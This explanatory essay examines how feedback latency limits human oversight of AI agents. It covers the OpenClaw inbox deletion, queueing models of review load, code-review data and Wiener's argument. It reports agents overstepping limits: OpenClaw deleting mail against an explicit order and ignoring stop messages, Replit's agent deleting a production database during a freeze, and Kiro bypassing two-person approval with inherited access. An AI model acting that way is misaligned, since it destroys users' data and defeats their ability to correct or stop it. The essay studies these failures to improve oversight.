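# How slow human feedback limits oversight of capable AI agents acting for a single user

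## One user, one agent and the loop between them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on computers or in the world, with little step-by-step instruction. For example, an agent asked to tidy a mailbox searches, reads, sorts and deletes messages until it finishes or someone stops it, without the user telling it which messages to open. The person an agent acts for is its principal, and when there is only one, "the user" means the same person. Oversight is the user's ability to see, judge and change what the agent does.

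People need time to notice an agent's mistake, understand it and correct it, and a fast agent can act many times in the meantime. Feedback latency is the time from an agent's action to when a human correction of it takes effect. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already worried about this kind of delay in 1960. The delay now matters in everyday use because people give agents free access to their email and files.

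### An inbox in February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. It came out in November 2025 and spread quickly. Krebs on Security (2026) described it as most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, programs, the web, and chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw can also start work without a prompt.

Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. After testing it for weeks on a small test mailbox without trouble, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts, so Yue was adding a mailbox, with a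 condition attached, to a cleanup already in progress.

The agent began deleting email. Yue posted her side of the exchange on X on 23 February, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) republished it on his blog with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands on her mail. One command included a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not already on its keep list. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

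Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a later message in which she told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host" (the computer it ran on).

Her explanation is based on how the software handles long conversations. The language model inside an agent can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The window holds both the conversation and whatever the agent has read, so a large mailbox fills it quickly. When space runs short, OpenClaw performs compaction. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* explains that this process replaces the older conversation with a short summary and keeps recent messages intact. Tom's Hardware compared the result to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail.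 Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost her original instruction in the process, retaining the task without the condition she had attached to it.

In an exchange reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone on X suggested to Yue that other standing instructions might have pushed the agent to act on its own. She replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its configuration files. She said she might have missed one, but she had not figured that part out.

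The story comes from one person's posts, so its reliability is open to question. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, and found it odd that Yue never sent the word "stop" on its own, which would reportedly have aborted the run. The scale of the loss is also uncertain. Windows Central put it at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. One piece of circumstantial evidence supports Yue's account. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that would abort a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". Yue had typed both, and the developers would have had little reason to add them if they had already worked.

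### The parts of the loop

Each command the agent ran on Yue's mail was a tool call, a single action by an agent on something outside itself. Sending an email is also a tool call. The case went through six steps from the user's first request to the end of the trouble, and most work by agents under human oversight goes through the same steps.

1. Instruction: the user tells the agent what to do. Yue did this once, in the chat.
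2. Action: the agent makes tool calls. Here it searched the inbox and trashed what it found, in batches.
3. Observation: the user sees what the agent is doing. Yue saw its commands arrive on her phone.
4. Judgment: the user decides whether it is what they wanted. At 6:00 Yue was still asking for an explanation. By 6:01 she had made up her mind.
5. Correction: the user tells the agent to do something else, or to stop. She sent three such messages in three minutes.
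6. Effect: the correction changes what the agent does. None of the three managed this, and killing the processes did.

The last two steps are separate in software, which is easy to miss because a person told to stop usually does so at once. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which documents a later version than the one Yue used, a message sent during a run by default reaches the model only after it has finished its current tool calls. The next few deletions will therefore still go through even after a user has sent the right instruction.

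The agent keeps working on step two while the user goes through steps three to six. The only thing in the set-up that made Yue's agent wait for her was a sentence in the chat, and compaction removed it.

The stop command failed because OpenClaw recognized too few phrases. The developers have since widened the list, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of Yue's messages, so typing "STOP OPENCLAW" today stops the agent. A working stop command at 6:01 would have saved whatever the agent deleted between then and her arrival at the Mac mini, but not any mail it deleted while she was still working out what was happening. The lost instruction explains why the deleting began, but how much the agent deleted depended on how long Yue took to notice the problem, understand it and get a correction to take effect.

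### Two places to correct an agent

"Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment," Yue wrote afterwards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well in accordance with the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Here that entity was Yue, and the agent was misaligned in the modest sense that it did what she had told it not to do. The episode can be explained without assuming that the agent had a purpose of its own. Human oversight works through two separate loops. Developers use it to produce alignment in the first place, and users fall back on it when alignment turns out to be imperfect.

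Yue was in the run-time loop, where a user watches the agent work and corrects it to change what it does next in that task. The correction doesn't change the model inside the agent. If it arrives in time, it saves the remaining emails, but it doesn't help another user who gives another copy of OpenClaw the same order the next morning.

The training loop runs through the developer. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. In the relevant kind of training, people judge samples of what the model did, and the developer uses their judgments to make approved behaviour more likely. This loop has the same six steps, spread over a longer time, and a correction takes effect in a later version of the model. Because it affects everyone who runs that version, a correction has a much broader effect than anything a user can achieve from a phone,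 even when the judgment behind it is mistaken.

Critch and Krueger count real-time interaction with people "during training or deployment" as one kind of instruction, which is reasonable for listing the ways a person can steer a system. A study of delay has to separate training from deployment, because late feedback causes different harm in each. A late correction during deployment means more unwanted actions in the world. In training, the model may go on producing unwanted behaviour, and may even receive approval for it, before anyone finds out what was wrong with that behaviour.

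When Yue confronted OpenClaw afterwards, the agent admitted that it had violated her instruction and recorded a hard rule in a file called MEMORY.md: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." According to Tom's Hardware, the contents of that file effectively survive compaction, so the rule should outlast the session, which is a real improvement on an instruction given in chat. But the rule belongs to the run-time loop, because recording it did not train the model. The software supplies the text to the same model on later occasions, for this one user, and the model can still fail to act on it. The agent also wrote "It won't happen again", but it had only the rule in the file to prevent a repeat.

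### Why one user is the simplest case

A week after the post, speakers were discussing Yue's inbox on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asked how people can delegate to agents "in a trusted way". Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders and then the number of AI systems, so "single/single" delegation involves one person and one system. An institution can count as the single human if it is organised and united enough for the system to treat it as one person. They leave open the question of when that assumption is safe.

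When an agent serves several principals, their wishes can conflict, which is a separate problem from slow feedback. An agent that manages a shared mailbox for two business partners may please one by deleting what the other wanted to keep. Someone has to decide whose wishes count, and for how much, before anyone can call its behaviour right or wrong. With one user, this problem does not arise. Yue said plainly that she wanted her mail left alone until she had seen a list. Nobody else involved wanted anything different, so a theory of how to weigh competing preferences would not have saved any of her messages.

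Something still went wrong, then, and its cause has to lie elsewhere. Critch and Krueger offer a useful way to look for it. They name three human abilities that delegation needs:

- Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do.
- Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
- Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving the system, especially when the user cannot understand or instruct it by the normal means.

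Yue's comprehension failed first, before the agent had touched anything. She did not foresee that a full context window could wipe out her order, and after weeks of good behaviour on the toy inbox she trusted the agent to follow it. She called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. Her mistake is understandable, since a small test never fills the window and so could not have revealed the fault.

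Yue's instructions failed twice, first when compaction removed her original order and again when she tried to replace it from her phone. Critch and Krueger distinguish instruction from control. They concede that pulling out a plug is in a sense an instruction to switch off, but unlike a keyboard, the plug can override every other channel. By that test, nothing Yue typed amounted to control, because her messages went through the same chat channel as her requests and had no special power over the agent. She had control only at the Mac mini, which she had to run to reach.

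Yue did regain control in the end, so by the bare definition she had that ability all along. The definition covers whether a person can take back control, but not how long that takes or what the system does in the meantime, although Critch and Krueger quote Wiener elsewhere on machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. The same gap affects the other two abilities. Yue came to understand what her agent was doing and found words for what she wanted instead, but only after it had started deleting. The delay would hardly matter with an agent that makes one tool call an hour.

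Critch and Krueger themselves warn against focusing on one user and one system for too long. They argue that any AI system powerful enough to matter will attract other people who want a share of control, that its creators may disagree over how to use it, and that others will buy or copy it. Methods that satisfy a single user may then be inadequate. The warning is sound, but these problems add to the problem of delay. A second person watching the inbox might have noticed the deletions sooner than Yue did, or might have argued with her about whether to shut the agent down, but the agent would have kept deleting in the meantime.

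## What feedback latency is and what it is not

A user's correction takes several stages to reach an agent, and each stage takes time. Suppose an agent is sorting a photo archive into folders by date, moving one file every two seconds, and has mixed up the day and the month. The feedback latency is the sum of five intervals, starting from the agent's first wrong move.

| Interval | What happens in the example | Time |
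|---|---|---|
| Until the effect shows | The first wrong folders appear on the user's screen | 1 min |
| Until the user notices | The user, busy with something else, looks over and sees summer photos filed under January | 2 min |
| Until the user understands | The user works out that the agent is swapping day and month | 1.5 min |
| Until the user decides | The user chooses to stop the agent instead of letting it finish and repairing the folders later | 0.5 min |
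| Until the correction takes effect | The agent finishes its current batch and stops | 0.5 min |

The total latency is 5.5 minutes, or 330 seconds. Exposure is the number of actions the agent takes during the latency. For an agent working at a steady pace, it equals the action rate times the latency. Here, the agent moves one file every two seconds, so it moves 165 files in that time.

Splitting the delay into intervals shows how many files each remedy could save. A stop button that worked instantly would save only 15 of the 165 files. A user who happened to be watching would save 60, as would one who stopped the agent before working out the cause. Halving the agent's speed would save half the files without shortening the delay. In the inbox case, the last interval was the long one, because Yue had made up her mind by 6:01 but nothing she typed took effect.

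### What is known about the intervals

One action every two seconds is quick for a single agent. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that long agent tasks often run to 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, or one step every 20 to 60 seconds. At that pace, 5.5 minutes of latency means an exposure of roughly 5 to 17 steps. One action every two seconds is still a realistic combined rate for someone who runs a dozen agents at once.

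Zhou and colleagues also watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly checked the result, then searched the agent's history for the error, corrected it and had the work redone. Checking, searching and correcting match the later intervals in the table fairly well. The time spent redoing the work is separate from the latency and begins after it ends. The study gives no estimate of how long people take to notice a mistake on their own, because in four of the five tasks the researchers told participants to check only at the end.

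The effect of a mistake can take most of a task to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from one collection, the error entered at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run's length. In 72 percent of all 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, so a user reading the log might have caught the mistake well before a user waiting for the result. A language model annotated the runs, though it placed the error within one step of existing human labels in 59 percent of the 88 runs. No people took part in the runs, so the figures measure when a clue was available, not when a user would have noticed it.

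Counting actions gives only a rough measure of how much harm an agent can do before feedback arrives. In the photo example, some of the 165 files end up in the right place, because a date such as 25 July cannot be misread with the day and month swapped. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. After those two actions, further delay wasted time without adding to the damage. By contrast, a single command that empties a mailbox causes a very large loss with an exposure of one action. When actions differ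 this much, the harm they can do is a better measure of exposure than their number.

Delay can be useful because agents sometimes recover from their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats the choice to wait or step in after an error alarm as a tradeoff between the chance of recovery and the delay and cost of further work. In 34 of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agents attempted some response but never fully removed the error. Because these runs were all failures, they cannot show how often agents correct their own errors.

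### Four failures that resemble delay

Oversight can also fail for reasons other than latency and result in the same unwanted actions. One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine that the agent had paused after its first wrong action until the user had reviewed it and responded. If the user would then have corrected the mistake, the problem was latency; if not, faster feedback would not have prevented the failure.

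Reviewing capacity is the amount of work a person can check in a given period, whereas latency is the time one correction takes. Someone who clears a hundred reports every Friday afternoon has plenty of capacity but may answer Monday's mistake four days late. Someone else may answer within seconds but manage only three requests an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines capacity as adequate when the number of outputs, multiplied by the time a proper review of one takes, does not exceed the reviewer's available time. At one minute per output, a reviewer can check 480 outputs in an eight-hour day. Freezing the agent would let the user deal with any one mistake, but it would not let them review more than 480 outputs that day.

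Some mistakes would get past the user however long the agent stayed frozen. A user who reads no Japanese cannot check a Japanese contract by looking at it for longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include this limit in a model of people reviewing AI drafts. They write the probability that an error remains after a review of length r as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the probability of an error without any review, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and p∞ is the share of drafts with errors that no amount of review removes. Suppose 20 drafts in 100 contain an error, the reviewer cannot find 5 of those errors, and every ten minutes of review halves the remaining errors that the reviewer can find. Ten minutes per draft then leaves 12.5 drafts with errors on average, twenty minutes leaves 8.75, and the number never falls below 5 however long the review takes.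 The curve is an assumption of the model, and Bartolucci and Vivo did not measure it, but it separates errors the reviewer could catch with more time from errors that require help with judging difficult work.

Inattention is harder to separate from latency because inattention can cause latency. A user who goes to lunch while the agent runs and spots its mistake an hour later was slow to notice, and freezing the agent while the user was away would have prevented the damage. A user who approves a request without reading it would do the same with a frozen agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such lapses to the user's role. They argue that users have to pursue their own goal while supervising an agent that produces material faster than they can meaningfully review it, and that repeated requests cause approval fatigue. By this account, a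 fast agent can wear down the attention users need to correct it quickly, so the same user may be both inattentive and slow to respond.

An agent can also receive a correction in time and continue anyway. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of failure. It separates cases in which nobody intervened in time from cases in which an intervention or a handover failed, because the people involved had different options in each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes an overseer's ability to act from the availability of a workable intervention. Delay can damage both, since a user may understand the situation too late or find that the useful intervention is no longer possible.

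Three incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount test these distinctions. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him, and he spent two hours trying to get it to act as a search tool again. Because a chatbot of this kind replies only when the user writes, he could take as long as he liked over each message, and the chatbot received every objection immediately. More time would not have helped, because the chatbot carried on despite his corrections.

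In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, the live data his business ran on, during a freeze that forbade any changes. The founder found out afterwards, but faster feedback would not have prevented the loss, because the deletion was the agent's first wrong action. The agent had disregarded an instruction that was already in force, and only a check before the deletion or a way to restore the data could have helped.

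In the same year, Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, a rule that gives reviewers as much time as they need. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the approval, so the reviewers' speed did not affect whether the change went through. Slow detection may have prolonged the outage, but the thirteen hours also include the repair, so they don't measure feedback latency.

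Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the people who deploy an agent decide how much it does between the points where the user is involved, and that this heavily affects what the user can see, stop and undo. The same model can therefore leave one user with seconds to react and another with no time. We cannot tell from their incidents how common latency is compared with the other failures, because incident databases record how people and agents interact unevenly.

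### How limited capacity turns into delay

A shortage of reviewing time produces latency whenever work has to wait its turn. Suppose the photo agent now puts doubtful moves on a list for the user to check and keeps working in the meantime. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, and the user can review μ a minute, one at a time and in order. If the review times also vary at random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, the mean time from request to answer is

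1/(μ − λ) minutes

as long as λ is smaller than μ. With reviews that take one minute on average, μ is 1. At 0.8 requests a minute the mean time is 1/0.2, or 5 minutes, and at 0.95 it is 1/0.05, or 20 minutes. The review itself still takes only one of those minutes. At one request a minute the backlog has no stable level and tends to grow for as long as the work goes on, even though the user can on average review exactly as much as comes in.

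Requests back up because they arrive irregularly. In a quiet spell the user has nothing to review and cannot save the spare time for later, while a burst of requests leaves a backlog. The busier the user, the less spare time they have to clear it. An agent that makes 30 moves a minute sends 0.8 requests a minute if it flags about one move in 38, and 0.95 if it flags one in 32. At the second, slightly more cautious setting, the agent makes an average of 600 moves before the user answers a request, compared with 150 at the first.

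Uneven review times make the wait longer still. In the more general formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the mean wait before a review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up, and c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. At 0.95 requests a minute, reviews that all took exactly one minute would mean a wait of 9.5 minutes. With exponential review times, c is 1 and the wait is 19 minutes. If most reviews took seconds and a few took a quarter of an hour, so that c was 2, the wait would be 47.5 minutes with the same average workload. A few difficult cases can therefore delay all the easy ones behind them.

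Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking less, and in Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is the rational response to congestion. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so the reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* cites similar evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents fell. Overload can therefore make reviews worse while the waiting time looks acceptable.

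Rules about when to involve a person need to account for the queue. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, applies a version of the formula for several reviewers and treats human review as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the undo window. If nobody can answer within that window, the system blocks the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a limit on each reviewer's load, beyond which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

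The formula 1/(μ − λ) does not apply to a single agent that stops whenever it asks a question, because it never has more than one request open and so cannot build a queue. Its delay appears as idle time. If it works for 1.25 minutes between requests (0.8 requests per minute of work) and then waits one minute for the answer, it is idle 44 percent of the time. Raising the rate to 0.95 requests per minute of work, which quadrupled the delay for the agent that kept going, raises this agent's idle share only to 49 percent. The agent also takes no further actions while the user is thinking. Several agents that stop to wait for the same user can form a queue, but never one longer than the number of agents. The formula also describes a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to a ten-minute task.

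### A company where output outgrew review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

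Developers started using AI tools at different times. He et al. compared the change in each developer's monthly output after that point with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This controls for stable differences between developers and for events that affected the whole company at once. It cannot remove every source of bias, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

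Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate associates AI use with output about 1.46 times a developer's earlier level. Two stricter methods found a smaller effect of starting to use AI, and neither result was statistically significant. Reviewers had to handle the pull requests whatever caused the increase. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

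The company closed the gap mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

Delay increased for changes that people reviewed properly. Before the surge, nine in ten merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first piece of code. This time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed human review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same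 author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues treat that comparison as a correlation, since AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the data do not capture.

These results fit the prediction that overloaded reviewers check less, although the study did not test Bartolucci and Vivo's model. If reviews had already taken up more than half of the reviewers' available time, doubling the load without changing how they worked would have made the queue grow indefinitely. The company avoided that by giving up some human review. The rates of merged and reversed changes stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that such measures can miss defects and maintenance problems.

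Evidence from outside the company is weaker but broadly similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. This figure reflects reviewers' perceptions of their workload and is not based on timings.

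The hours in the company's records run from the first piece of code until the pull request is merged or closed. They are not feedback latency in the strict sense, because a mistake in the code doesn't reach the product until the merge. A slow review before then mainly adds waiting time. When a change is merged without human review, feedback latency runs from the merge until someone has noticed and understood a defect and a fix has taken effect, but He and colleagues could not measure this because they had no data linking defects to the changes that caused them.

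## The argument that slow feedback defeats control

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people can lose control of machines simply by understanding them too slowly. A software company can hold a code change until somebody has read it, but many machines do not wait for human review.

He was answering a common opinion of the time, that a machine can do only what people have put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. The programmers had chosen which features of a position the programs could weigh, but the programs set the weights, and their tactics could surprise the programmers.

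Wiener accepted that people may in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but he was concerned about how long this takes. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner, just as a driver can see a wall, understand the danger and still brake too late.

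People also need to see the results of their actions so far to decide what to correct. Wiener illustrated this by comparing paralysis, which takes away movement, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may work normally but the patient cannot sense their position and so cannot stand up. A user who has a perfect off switch but does not know when to press it is like the patient with ataxia. Yue, whose stop messages had no effect, was closer to a paralyzed patient.

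### The bottle factory

Wiener's clearest example of missing information is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt from unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose the factory makes 20,000 bottles a day at a cost of 10 cents each. Over six months, or 182 days, it spends $364,000 making 3.64 million bottles. If the owner had checked his sales every week and stopped the line at once, he would have lost about $14,000. The machinery runs at the same speed in both cases and he could have switched it off on any day, so the larger loss comes entirely from his delay in checking sales.

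The order to make as many bottles as possible may have been sensible at first, since the owner's mistake was failing to stop production at a particular time. Wiener does not explain what changed. He advised that people who start a machine too "fast and irrevocable" for them to interfere with should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. For the factory, that purpose would have been to make as many bottles as customers will buy. The owner could have specified this on the first day only if he had thought about falling sales while sales were good.

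### Four premises

For an AI agent with one user, Wiener's argument comes down to four premises:

1. The agent acts faster than the user can understand what it is doing.
2. The user cannot reverse some of the effects in the time a correction takes.
3. The agent sometimes departs from what the user wants.
4. Nothing faster than the user stands in for the user.

The conclusion is that some harmful departures will go uncorrected. This follows only if the premises are true of the same actions. If an agent made mistakes only when renaming files and did irreversible things only when paying bills, all four premises would be true but no lasting harm would follow. Such a division is unlikely in long and varied work, though a user can get closer to it by denying the agent access to their bank account.

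A simple product shows how the premises combine. The expected number of uncorrected harmful departures is

N × d × a × r × (1 − m)

where

- N is the number of actions the agent takes;
- d is the share of actions that are harmful departures from what the user wants;
- a is the share of those departures that the agent completes before the user can understand and stop them;
- r is the share of the completed ones that the user cannot reverse by the time a correction takes effect;
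- m is the share of the remaining cases that something faster than the user catches in time.

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the previous one, so the formula does not assume that the four are independent. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 500 is a harmful departure, for a total of 20. If the agent completes three quarters of these before the user can intervene, 15 remain, and if one in ten of those is irreversible, 1.5 remain. A faster check that catches 80 percent of them reduces the number to 0.3, or one uncorrected departure in about 33,000 actions.

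These inputs are invented, but their product can be used to sort the objections. An objection contradicts the conclusion if it reduces one of the factors to zero. If it only makes a factor smaller, the harm becomes rarer, and someone has to keep that factor small. The conclusion is also modest, because the user or the faster check deals with nearly all of the 20 departures in the example. Slow feedback defeats control over particular actions, and how serious that is depends on what those actions can destroy.

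### Speed is a choice

A user can slow an agent down, as Wiener's driver could have driven more slowly, or make it wait for approval before it acts. Slowing it down reduces the harm it can do before the user responds, as it would have for the photo archive.

The argument's conclusion does not hold for actions that must wait for the user's approval. If the agent cannot send an email until the user has understood and approved it, a is zero for emails. But waiting takes up the user's time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work on their own. Waiting also does harm in some tasks, such as defending a server against an attack.

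A pause does not help with work that the user cannot judge, such as the Japanese contract, and Wiener would not promise that people could understand a machine's behaviour within any given number of years. A user who cannot follow a proposed action will eventually approve it anyway or give up on the task. So the objection succeeds for actions that the user can judge and has time to wait for. For everything else, the user must still decide which actions the agent should hold back.

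How far an agent gets ahead of its user when it works without pausing depends on its speed and on how hard its work is to understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully. This is mainly because they take fewer actions, for example by writing a program in one go instead of revising it repeatedly. The user can therefore have a lot of work to understand even when the agent has taken few actions.

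Suppose an agent works s times as fast as a skilled person, and the user needs a fraction u of that person's working time to understand the work. The user can keep up only while s × u is below 1. At four times human speed, the user has to understand work that would take a person an hour in less than 15 minutes. With three such agents running at once, the limit is 5 minutes.

Agents are also getting faster. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings on a computer-use test, compared with roughly 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher on the test. If OpenAI's own figures carry over to ordinary use, a user who had 15 minutes to understand an hour of the earlier agent's work would now have 8 minutes to understand the same amount of work.

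METR's testing is an example of people taking longer than agents. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take around a day. Programs and staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people check the suspicious ones. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Broken infrastructure and faulty tasks cause part of the delay, so not all of that time is spent understanding what the agents did. METR can wait because the runs take place in a test environment.

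### What METR's time horizons measure

METR is better known for a different figure, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how long agents run. METR sets the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them and averaging the times of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve to the model's results to predict the chance of success at each task length.

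The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that in January 2026 she had forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they took humans. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

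*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, from the news site The Information. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the older pace.

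The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the agent runs, so it supports the premise about speed only indirectly. An agent working at four times human speed, for example, would finish a 40-hour task in 10 hours. As horizons grow, users can hand over larger tasks. A user who looks only at the finished result then has more work to understand at once, and an early mistake has more time to affect later work.

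Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Using internal company data, he finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. On METR's chart, the 80 percent horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already four hours in early 2026. If Naam is right, users have less reason to hand over week-long tasks, which would keep their feedback more frequent. But an agent that fails at a half-hour task may still fail quickly, and more failures give the user more to correct. His criticism weakens forecasts of what agents will soon do much more than it weakens Wiener's argument.

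### Most actions are reversible

Most of what an agent does on a computer has no lasting effect, such as reading files, running searches and moving things that the user can move back. This makes r small. The argument, however, is about exceptions, such as Replit's agent deleting a production database. An email to the wrong person is another, because nobody can recall it once that person has read it.

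Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible loss. The factory owner could have melted down any one bottle and recovered the glass, but he could not get back six months of wages and fuel. An agent that makes many small purchases from a user's account could do similar damage.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that agents' actions can be reliably undone. Rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an agent has taken irreversible actions. Automatic shutdown has a similar weakness because someone has to specify its triggers in advance. Article 14 of the AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing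 it is technically feasible.

Their doubts are weakest for an agent that works on a copy of the user's files. Inside the copy, r is zero, because the agent's mistakes don't affect the originals. But the user still has to understand the work before deciding to replace the originals with the copy. Moving the burden to that one decision is often an improvement, since the user can make it when they are ready.

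### A well-aligned agent needs few corrections

An agent that never departed from what its user wanted would bring d to zero and need no corrections. Wiener recommended much the same thing when he told people to get the purpose right before starting the machine. People who raise this objection therefore agree with him about what to do, but disagree about whether anyone can do it well enough.

Perfect obedience to the original order ruined the bottle factory's owner. A well-aligned agent would have looked at the unsold stock and stopped the line, or at least asked about it. To do that, it would have needed to know what the order was for.

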